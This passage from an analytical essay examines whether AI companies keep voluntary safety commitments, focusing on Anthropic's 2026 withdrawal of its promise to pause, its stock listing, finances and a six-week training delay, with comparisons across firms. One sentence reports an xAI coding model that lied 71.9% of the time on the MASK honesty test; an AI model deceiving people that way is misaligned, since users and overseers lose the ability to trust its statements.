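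Some future safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting a model from theft by the most capable governments. RAND considered that level of security "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic didn't expect that help soon, because there was little interest in Washington in AI safety rules.

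### Dropped because of competition

Critics answer that the promise was supposed to withstand competition. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog post, calls the policy "the mast it untied", referring to the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has himself tied to the mast so that he can't follow the Sirens' song. A promise to pause is similar because it matters only when the company would rather go on. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023 and could foresee that they would be tempted to keep going if it paused.

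Anthropic could not foresee how governments would respond. Its plan relied on them stepping in before the safeguards became too difficult, and they hadn't done so by 2026. This change in circumstances makes the decision to drop the promise easier to defend, but the 2023 promise didn't say that Anthropic would stop only if governments helped.

The timing can support either side. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic said that its latest model had not reached the next threshold for AI research, but that it was becoming harder to be sure. A critic can say that Anthropic kept the promise while that was easy and dropped it when it might become difficult. Anthropic answers that it's better to change a rule before reaching the threshold than to break it afterwards.

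When Anthropic withdrew the promise, it had just raised $30 billion, the largest round in its history, at a valuation of $380 billion. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, it was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise, so its valuation had grown almost a hundredfold. The slack-resources hypothesis would lead us to expect a company to be more willing to keep such a promise as it grew richer, unless the cost of keeping it had grown even faster than the company's resources.

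The cost of a pause had grown. If a pause had kept Anthropic's sales at their February rate of $14 billion a year throughout the second quarter of 2026, the company would have sold $3.5 billion of services that quarter instead of about $11.5 billion. The difference of about $8 billion is 57% of its annual revenue at the February rate, and more than a quarter of the money it had just raised. This estimate is probably too high for a short pause, because some new customers would have bought the existing models and Anthropic would have saved money on training. It could probably have afforded to pause for a few months, but a pause of several years might have ruined it.

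A large funding round doesn't show that investors demanded the change. Anthropic's argument was about influence, not a lack of money to stop, and claims about influence are harder to check than claims about finances. Its unusual ownership structure didn't protect the promise either. The board has to approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust. Some trustees may have found the argument convincing, but their views don't seem to be public.

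### Who decides whether Anthropic is ahead?

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a significant lead, and it doesn't say how many months make a lead significant or what it means by "soon". It also has a financial interest in the answer. A company could honestly tell its customers that it has the best models and tell its reviewers that the race is close, because a small lead is enough to sell a product.

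Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence about its competitors' progress or strong evidence about their safeguards, so uncertainty makes it easier to carry on. Rivals keep their unreleased models secret, and the company concedes in Appendix A that it will often know too little to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. It says it would then use its best judgment. A stricter rule would require Anthropic to delay unless it had clear evidence that a rival was close.

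Outside review helps, but it has limits. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's August Risk Report with access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the private figures, just under the threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic hadn't crossed it.

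METR's separate *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much outsiders still have to take on trust. It reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but competition then limits what the public can learn about a safety decision as well as what the company is willing to promise. METR was also judging how fast Anthropic was moving, and a reviewer would need similar access to its rivals to judge its lead.

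### Better withdrawn than broken

The best defence of the change is that a false promise is worse than none. If Anthropic's leaders had already decided that they wouldn't pause alone, keeping the promise would have misled the governments, employees and customers who relied on it. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, similarly argues that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. OpenAI handled its own promise worse. It didn't give its safety team the computing power it had pledged, and it never publicly withdrew the pledge.

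Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic but gives his personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He admits that people could easily have got the impression of a binding promise. The warning makes the change less of a betrayal, but it also made the original promise weaker than many people thought.

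The claim that the promise couldn't be kept is more doubtful. Anthropic may never be able to build some of the safeguards alone, but it promised to stop if they weren't ready, and a company can always stop. It couldn't stop for long and remain among the leading developers, however. Losing that position would be a serious loss, though a company that puts safety first might still accept it.

The main point of Anthropic's original promise to pause was that it applied whatever competitors did. On that reading, Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. A defender could say that Anthropic only narrowed it, because Appendix A keeps a duty to pause in some cases.

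GovAI welcomed the Risk Reports and roadmaps, but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. It hoped other companies would copy them, but worried that some would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering enough in return. OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its safeguards in response to a less careful rival before Anthropic's change, so a developer that has not yet made such an exception can now cite two large competitors that have.

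## Anthropic's stock market listing and its training delay

Nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November 2026, eleven days after the company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange. Anthropic's remaining duties to delay probably didn't require it. The delay is the clearest test of investor pressure so far, because a newly listed company was holding back its main product. But it was an easier test than the dates suggest, because investors could read about the delay before they bought shares, and the shares gave them very little say over it.

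### Who can decide what

Anthropic has five classes of shares and offered only one to the public. The classes have the following powers, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October.

| Class | Holders | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | No vote, unless the law requires one |
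| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the directors the trust doesn't choose |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A vote on certain limited matters |

Public investors therefore can't outvote the founders, even if they all vote together. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports, citing sources, that the extra votes were meant to help insulate Anthropic's leaders from outside shareholders.

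The trust could in principle replace most of a board that put profit before safety, but its power in practice is less certain. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the board had seven seats in early October. The trust had the right to fill four, one of which was vacant. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela held two, and investors had elected the seventh director. The chief executive could break a tie, so Amodei could win a vote against all the trust's directors if his sister and the investors' director agreed with him. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thought the trust looked like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

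Outside shareholders can do little to enforce any of this. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over its duty to balance profit against its public purpose if they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Customers and the general public can't sue over it. Courts tend to accept the balance directors choose if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest. A lawsuit claiming that a six-week delay was too long would probably fail, and so would one claiming it was too short.

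Shareholders have even less control over the trust. Its agreement wasn't public in October, so they couldn't check exactly what the trustees had agreed to do. loops presumed that a large majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust, but found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that would let them override the trust.

### How much of the money is free

Investors without votes can still put pressure on a company that needs their money. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash before the listing, but it may still need more because estimates of its computing commitments are much higher. Mowshowitz put them at roughly $800 billion, while *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a much lower figure from the same filing.

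Anthropic left the total for its compute commitments blank in October. On 2 November it gave a total of $895.4 billion, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Eight days later it raised this to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion of that is due in the year from 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030, apparently including the first year's amount. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

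According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, after paying for its computing. It also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half, which he attributed to an accounting rule about notes that had gained value along with the company. In the third quarter, sales rose 47% to $17 billion, but Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed this mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than long-term contracts, and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations.

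The listing then brought in far more money than the company had ever raised at once. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a private sale alongside it. Adding the $131 billion, which probably dates from the end of June, gives a total of about $248 billion.

The table below shows how much of this is slack over three periods, excluding any money Anthropic could still raise. It assumes that sales stay at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year and that expenses other than contracted computing total $15 billion a year, which is a guess. It also assumes that computing payments run at a constant rate from the second year to the end of 2030. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

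| From October 2026 | Cash | Sales | Computing | Other costs | Slack | Slack without the listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 248 | 68 | 71 | 15 | **230** | 113 |
| Two years | 248 | 136 | 188 | 30 | **166** | 49 |
| To the end of 2030 | 248 | 288 | 452 | 64 | **20** | −97 |

Anthropic has a great deal of money for one or two years, but almost all of it is gone by the end of 2030. Without the stock market listing, the company would have been $97 billion short.

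Constant sales are a pessimistic assumption for a company growing this fast. Anthropic would have $164 billion left at the end of 2030 if sales averaged 50% more than the third-quarter rate, and would be $52 billion short if they averaged 25% less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the commitments are subject to conditions or termination rights. If that amount is spread evenly over the years, Anthropic could avoid about $108 billion of the payments due by 2030. However, EconoTimes noted that Anthropic may have to pay for some capacity even if it doesn't use it.

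Amodei has said that he takes this risk into account. At a conference in December 2025, he said that Anthropic has to order computing power years before it knows what the capacity will earn. The company loses customers to competitors if it orders too little and can't pay if it orders too much. He said it therefore plans around a low forecast, near the 10th percentile, which growth should exceed about nine times in ten.

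Anthropic can therefore afford a refusal that loses a large sum once much more easily than one that loses a smaller sum every year. Turning down a $5 billion contract once would barely change the figures in the table. Losing 10% of sales every year would cost about $29 billion by the end of 2030, more than the $20 billion left over.

### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from large amounts of text and other data. Amodei wrote that the next generation needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

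The security work protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. The alignment work is meant to make the model behave as its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company also moved more than 100 staff to safety work, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Its other research and development continued.

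Amodei announced two further measures in the same essay, which also proposed new laws. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security safeguards can keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. The release pause could be the most expensive of these measures, because it can keep finished products off the market and Amodei gave no end date.

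Outsiders can't easily check any of this. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next six weeks refining those models anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. After some earlier temporary slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. The November delay was also ad hoc, since Anthropic set the standard, chose the length and will decide when to resume.

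### The same delay as in the prospectus

Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). It said it needed better protection against theft of the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

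This is very probably the delay that Amodei described five weeks later. Both were pretraining delays meant mainly to protect weights, and their reported lengths, six weeks and more than a month, are consistent. If Anthropic had completed a separate delay by October, Amodei would have had good reason to mention it in an essay that listed the company's voluntary sacrifices. Some doubt remains because Amodei also gave alignment as a reason, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have said explicitly that the two delays are the same.

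The earlier disclosure makes the claim more believable, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks lawsuits, whereas an essay by its chief executive carries less legal risk. The disclosure also changes what we can learn from the case about investor pressure. Anthropic chose the delay while it was still privately owned, but at an awkward time, shortly before it needed to sell shares at a good price. The people who then bought shares had accepted the delay, or at least had the chance to read about it first.

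### What the delay cost and what it achieved

Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of what the delay will cost. It sold about $1.3 billion of services a week in the third quarter. If the new model raises sales by 10% and arrives six weeks late, Anthropic loses about $800 million in revenue, or just over 1% of a year's sales. A much more pessimistic assumption is that the whole business falls six weeks behind. At the third quarter's growth rate, that would lower sales by about 16%, or $11 billion a year. Anthropic could afford even that loss, which is about a twentieth of the first year's slack.

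The delay may also have saved some money. Anthropic was paying a premium for extra computing power, and chips not used for pretraining can serve customers or do other research. The savings depend on how easily the company could put those chips to other uses.

Amodei thinks the delay mainly hurts Anthropic's competitive position. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also wrote that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, but not always. In October he had read the prospectus as showing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The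 delay is evidence against that reading, though only for a short slowdown.

The delay will do little to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect. Its median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later, although the group thought this was slightly too low. Every two or three weeks of delay therefore postpones these capabilities by about one day. One likely reason the effect is so small is that researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait and use the improvements in the postponed training run.

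By the same model, the 14-day wait would achieve more if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of its own development. It would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait applies to each new frontier model and limits how soon one model can help build the next.

These estimates count only the days gained, but Anthropic says it wanted the time mainly for security and alignment. If thieves would otherwise have stolen the new model, six weeks of security work could matter far more than a three-day postponement. Still, the estimates make Amodei's description of the slowdown look exaggerated. On the day of the listing, he told CNBC that Anthropic could drive at 200 miles an hour and had chosen to go at perhaps 90 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). A delay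 of two or three days is a much smaller slowdown than that comparison implies.

### How investors responded

Investors bought the shares despite the delay. Anthropic sold them at $83. On the first day they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, while the Nasdaq index fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The next day they closed at $88.91. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that the investment bank Needham recommended buying them and set a target price of $150. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, put the company's value after the first day at $1.3 trillion, while Huamani put it at $1.75 trillion, probably because they counted different shares.

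The offer price doesn't show that investors approved of the delay. They may have thought it too short to matter, or they may have wanted to own part of a fast-growing company whatever it did about safety. Nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for without the delay. The share price after 30 November is no better a test, because Amodei announced several measures at once and investors already knew about the one most likely to affect the next model.

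Some of Anthropic's new shareholders have other ways to influence it. Broadcom, which supplies it with computing equipment and offers it financing, bought about $1 billion of shares, according to Zinner. Google invested about $10 billion, which halved the further financing Anthropic could request from it to $10 billion. Rijo reported that Anthropic also owes Google's cloud business about $121.3 billion under its contracts. Such a supplier has influence even without a vote, because Anthropic would have to negotiate with it if sales fell short.

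The voting structure also doesn't remove pressure from inside the company. Dario Amodei's fortune rose from about $14 billion before the listing to $22.7 billion on the first day, according to Huamani. He and the other founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, but the promise is voluntary. Many employees own shares too, and they could sell 10% of them on the day of the listing. Citing Altman's quick return to OpenAI in 2023, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who at Anthropic could say no. If its employees wanted to protect the share price, the trust's directors might find it as hard to resist them as OpenAI's board did to resist its own staff.

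At the opening bell Amodei promised to pace training and release, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". In early December Anthropic was still keeping to the six-week delay, but it had been listed for only about two weeks. It hadn't yet reported a quarter's results as a listed company, so shareholders had not yet had reason to blame the delay for disappointing sales. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggested that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. Anthropic could face that test in 2027 if its safeguards aren't ready in January and a rival releases a better model in the meantime.

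## Whether cash, lead or investor control predicted the outcomes

A company's cash, lead and type of owner were poor predictors of whether it would keep a commitment. The cost of keeping the commitment was a somewhat better predictor, especially when nobody could say how long that cost would last. The table compares sixteen commitments by nine companies. Costs are shares of one year's revenue unless stated otherwise, and "n/a" marks promises about a company's own models or finances, which involve no customer.

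| Commitment | Cash | Market share or lead | Who controlled the company | Cost of keeping it | Could the customer go elsewhere? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affectiva: no surveillance work, 2011 | Almost none | Small | Founders and investors | An investment of almost $40 million | Not known | Held until at least 2020 |
| Clearpath: no autonomous weapons, 2014 | Modest | Small | Not public | Future sales only | Not known | Held, widened in 2022 |
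| Kairos: no police sales, 2018 | Short | Small | Board | Not public | Easily | Unclear |
| Google: no renewal of Maven, 2018 | $109 billion | Among the AI leaders | Founders | 0.007% | Easily | Held |
| Google: no AI for weapons, 2018 | $109 billion | Among the AI leaders | Founders | Under 0.2% | Easily | Dropped in 2025 |
| IBM: no general-purpose face recognition, 2020 | $9 billion, with $63 billion of debt | Weak product | No dominant owner | About 0.02% | Easily | Narrowed by 2023 |
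| Amazon: no police face recognition, 2020 | $55 billion | Minor supplier | No dominant owner | Not public | Easily | Held in 2023 |
| Microsoft: no police face recognition, 2020 | $137 billion | No US police customers | No dominant owner | Future sales only | Easily | Held in 2023 |
| Microsoft: no mass surveillance on its cloud, 2025 | Ample | Large cloud supplier | No dominant owner | 0.01% to 0.06% | Easily | Enforced late and in part |
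| OpenAI: computing power for safety, 2023 | From investors | Among the leaders | Nonprofit's board | 20% of its computing power at the time | n/a | Dropped in 2024 |
| OpenAI: cap on investors' profits, 2019 | From investors | Among the leaders | Nonprofit's board | $10 billion of funding, 76% of revenue | n/a | Dropped in 2025 |
| OpenAI: no release of GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | $110 billion round | About level with Anthropic | Board chosen by nonprofit | About 0.7% | n/a | Held |
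| Anthropic: no Chinese-owned customers, 2025 | $13 billion round | Among the leaders | Board and trust | 6% to 10% | Not known | Held in early 2026 |
| Anthropic: two limits on military use, 2026 | $30 billion round | Among the leaders | Board and trust | 0.5%, or up to 26% with retaliation | Yes, over several months | Held |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall short, 2023 | $30 billion round in 2026 | Among the leaders | Board and trust | Up to 57% for a three-month pause | n/a | Dropped in 2026 |
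| Anthropic: six-week training delay, 2026 | $131 billion before listing | About level with OpenAI | Founders, board and trust | About 1% | n/a | Held so far |

These rows amount to fewer than sixteen separate tests, because eleven come from four companies. They also include only cases that became public, which probably makes survival look more common than it is. The possible causes tend to occur together. The three smallest companies had little cash, no dominant position and few other customers, so any difference between them and Google could come from any of these. The verdicts also depend on the date. A table drawn up at the end of 2024 would have listed both Google's weapons pledge and Anthropic's promise to pause as held.

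### Cash

Google, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft could easily have afforded to keep all six of their commitments, but they clearly kept only three. Of the three small companies, two kept their word, including Affectiva, which was nearly out of money at the time. The third case is unclear. The rich companies' record is no better than the poor ones', though the sample is tiny.

Changes within individual companies over time support the same conclusion. Google was much richer when it dropped its weapons pledge than when it made it, and Anthropic's valuation grew almost a hundredfold between when it promised to pause and when it withdrew that promise. OpenAI's removal of its profit cap is the best evidence for the slack-resources hypothesis, because the company badly needed money that investors were offering on condition that it restructured.

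*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists conditions that distort how much care a company takes, and two of them give a theoretical reason to expect poor companies to behave worse. One is having too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause, which limits what the company can lose by taking risks. The other is financial distress, when the need to survive affects every decision. But these conditions don't always lead to worse behavior. Affectiva had almost nothing to lose except the company itself, and it risked the company to make an ethical refusal.

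The cost of keeping a commitment was a better predictor of whether a company kept it than the company's cash was. Three commitments would have cost at least a fifth of a company's computing power or yearly revenue, and the companies dropped all three. Companies kept five of the eight commitments with a known cost of 10% or less. The main exceptions among the costly commitments are Affectiva's refusal and, if we count the retaliation Anthropic's executives feared, that company's limits on military use. Google and IBM gave up commitments that cost them almost nothing to keep. A low cost therefore seems to make a company more likely to keep a commitment, but the company may still drop it if it wants the business the commitment rules out.

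### Refusing a customer and delaying a model

Companies with and without a lead refused customers. Affectiva and Clearpath were small, IBM's product was weak, and Microsoft had no American police customers. Google was among the leaders in AI both when it made its weapons pledge and when it dropped it. Claude's strength made it harder to replace but also gave the Pentagon more reason to punish Anthropic, so it's hard to say whether that strength made refusing easier.

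A lead should matter more when a company delays its own model, because each month of delay shortens the lead. Trout describes frontier AI as a race for market share that companies see as a matter of survival, which pushes them to neglect some kinds of research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds an economic model of such a race and concludes that companies would not keep a voluntary pledge to slow down. It applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement in which AI and chip companies accepted internal controls and outside audits. The accord has no penalties and doesn't mention speed, so in the model it doesn't slow anyone down. If audits made safety research more productive, developers would respond to the lower risk by racing faster, which would cancel 26% to 34% of the gain.

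Anthropic's withdrawn promise fits that prediction. OpenAI's and Anthropic's delays in 2026 fit it less well, because neither company had a clear lead. But both delays lasted only about six or seven weeks, and a company can apparently hold back for that long without being ahead. No company in the table has tried to stop for a year, so we don't know whether a lead would make that possible.

### Who controlled the company

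Founders who held a majority of votes didn't reliably protect commitments. Larry Page and Sergey Brin could have kept Google's weapons pledge but let the company drop it. Companies without a dominant owner also have a mixed record. IBM narrowed its commitment, while Amazon's and Microsoft's bans on police use were still in force in 2023. Among companies that depended on investors, Affectiva kept its promise and OpenAI dropped two.

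Investors clearly changed the outcome in only one case, OpenAI's profit cap. The cap limited their returns, so they had the same reason to oppose it, and they could attach conditions and a deadline to their money. Anthropic's investors had no such common interest in the Pentagon dispute. Some feared a ban, while others thought that giving in would drive away staff and customers. Investor pressure may therefore be a better predictor of what happens to promises about investors' money than of what happens to promises about customers.

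Some writers think investors matter much more than this. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because the investors and computing suppliers who pay for training would not tolerate limits on their returns. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, similarly argue that AI companies' financial backers are betting on speed and won't let them slow down.

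Hermle and Leicht were right about the outcome, but less clearly about the cause. There are no reports that investors asked Anthropic to withdraw its promise, and the company later delayed training just before it needed to sell shares. But managers who know what investors want may act on it without being told, which would leave no record.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest checking which named person inside the company can stop a model, and whether anyone has ever used or tested that power. OpenAI has now used it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But that decision still needed the consent of OpenAI's leaders, because they can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews dangerous models.

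### Two decisions in the same week

The clearest comparison is between two decisions Anthropic made two days apart. On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei an ultimatum, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. On 26 February, Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms. The company had the same cash, lead, owners and chief executive on both days, so none of these can explain why it kept one commitment and dropped the other. These factors could still matter, since Anthropic might have given in on both if it had been poorer, or kept both if it had been far ahead of its rivals.

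A source told CNN's Duffy and Eadicicco that the policy change had nothing to do with the Pentagon talks. That is plausible, because such a long document probably took Anthropic months to write.

The promise to pause could have affected more of Anthropic's business than the limits on military use did. The limits ruled out only two applications, while a pause could have stopped the company's main work until it had safeguards that, by its own account, it might never be able to build alone.

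They also differed in cost, though the difference was less clear at the time than in hindsight. A three-month pause might have cost Anthropic up to $8 billion in sales, and a longer one more, against perhaps $2 billion to $5 billion for the Pentagon retaliation its executives feared. But in February Anthropic could not be sure that the retaliation would have a limit. It became the only American company ever publicly named a supply chain risk, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), so it had no earlier case to judge by. A clearer difference is that a court could reverse the retaliation, and largely did, but could not restore the lead a company loses during a pause.

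Breaking the limits would also have been obvious, because everyone would have known the day Amodei signed a contract for "all lawful uses". But whether a model has passed a danger threshold is a judgement the company makes itself. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. Still, Anthropic could have formally kept the promise and avoided pausing by finding every model safe enough. It chose to withdraw the promise openly, so fear of a visible reversal can't have been decisive.

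Anthropic could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons regardless of its rivals, but it thought the value of a pause depended on what they did.

We can't tell from one pair of decisions which of these differences mattered most, but other cases help. OpenAI's shelved model and Anthropic's training delay both held back a company's own product, and both rested on the company's own judgement. Both companies stuck to their decisions, probably because the delays were short. That suggests the pause promise failed mainly because it was open-ended and expensive. Google's weapons pledge was narrow and cheap, and anyone could see when Google abandoned it. Google abandoned it anyway, so these features don't protect a promise once a company's leaders want the work it rules out.

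### What studies of AI companies' commitments found

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Google and Meta pay for AI out of large advertising profits, and their founders hold most of the votes, while OpenAI and Anthropic relied on investors. Developers under both arrangements backed away, as would be expected if the kind of promise matters more than the company that makes it.

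For the index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators of safety. On a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Alibaba Cloud, part of one of China's richest technology companies, scored 0.87. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns, so the grades may be harsh. But anyone can confirm the retreat from pausing without the grades, by comparing the old and new policies.

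In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether sixteen companies had kept the eight commitments they made to the American government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its AI systems, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

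The sixteen companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI got 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, IBM 53% and Apple 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights from theft. Wealth doesn't explain the ranking, because Apple came last and Nvidia got only 50%, while Anthropic, a far smaller company, came second. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety, predicted scores much better than wealth did. Its six members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

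Those scores partly measure openness, since a company that kept a promise without publishing evidence got no credit. Wang and colleagues also had to interpret vague commitments, and their two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers. Few of the questions cover anything like a refusal, because publishing a model's limitations, for example, costs a company much less than turning away a customer.

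*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured more directly whether promises last by tracing 710 commitments through twelve revisions of companies' safety frameworks. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document or a non-binding section. Adding up the figures for each revision gives the following shares.

| Company | Changed commitments | Weakened, removed or moved | Share |
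|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32 | 30 | 94% |
| Anthropic | 117 | 103 | 88% |
| Naver | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| Microsoft | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| xAI | 66 | 43 | 65% |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | 23 | 58% |
| Meta | 24 | 11 | 46% |

At the three companies that depended on investors (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI), 82% of the changes were for the worse, compared with 59% at the four that could fund AI from other businesses. This is some evidence that cash matters, but the gap comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, as xAI did better than Microsoft and Naver. Anthropic's policy was also the most demanding to begin with, so it had more to weaken. The count leaves out new commitments, of which Meta added 57, and treats a minor reporting rule the same as a promise to pause.

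The figures warrant caution because AI models made by Anthropic did much of the coding and only Zhu checked it by hand. The count also leaves out five smaller revisions that Anthropic published with every edit marked.

### Does precise wording help?

A precise promise should be harder to abandon, because outsiders can tell when the company breaks it. Microsoft's ban on state and local police using its face service leaves little room for interpretation, and the company kept it. IBM never defined "general purpose" and relied on the phrase when it took the British Home Office contract. OpenAI also benefited from disputed wording in February 2026, when it released a coding model that it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher reports that OpenAI's framework appeared to require extra safeguards for such a model. OpenAI said the text was "ambiguous" and the requirement didn't apply,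 but two outside critics thought the text was clear.

Companies can break precise promises too. OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of its computing power and never delivered it. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, by Gallagher's account, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time and said the rule didn't cover models of that type. The stated limit didn't prevent the release, but outsiders could use it to see what xAI had done.

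Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Most frameworks hedged their commitments to pause with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Companies outside the five leading developers had the best scores on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to act on them.

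Companies also tend to make their policies less precise when they revise them, and Zhu found that they repeatedly removed numbers from thresholds. Google DeepMind once set a threshold for AI that speeds up research to, for example, twice the pace of 2020 to 2024, but now refers only to "historical rates". Zhu also found that companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Their own summaries failed to fully identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

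Vague promises may seem to be kept more often than they are because breaches are harder to prove. Suppose companies break half of their precise promises and half of their vague ones. If outsiders detect 90% of the breaches of precise promises but only 30% of the breaches of vague ones, 45% of the precise promises will seem broken, compared with 15% of the vague ones. This gives a company that cares about its reputation a reason to be vague, unless customers or regulators insist on detail.

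The law is a weak check so far. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 0.007% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its February 2026 rate. Anthropic met the requirement with a separate document that Gallagher considers much thinner than its voluntary policy, so the law doesn't enforce the company's most detailed promises.

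### Staff, publicity and conviction

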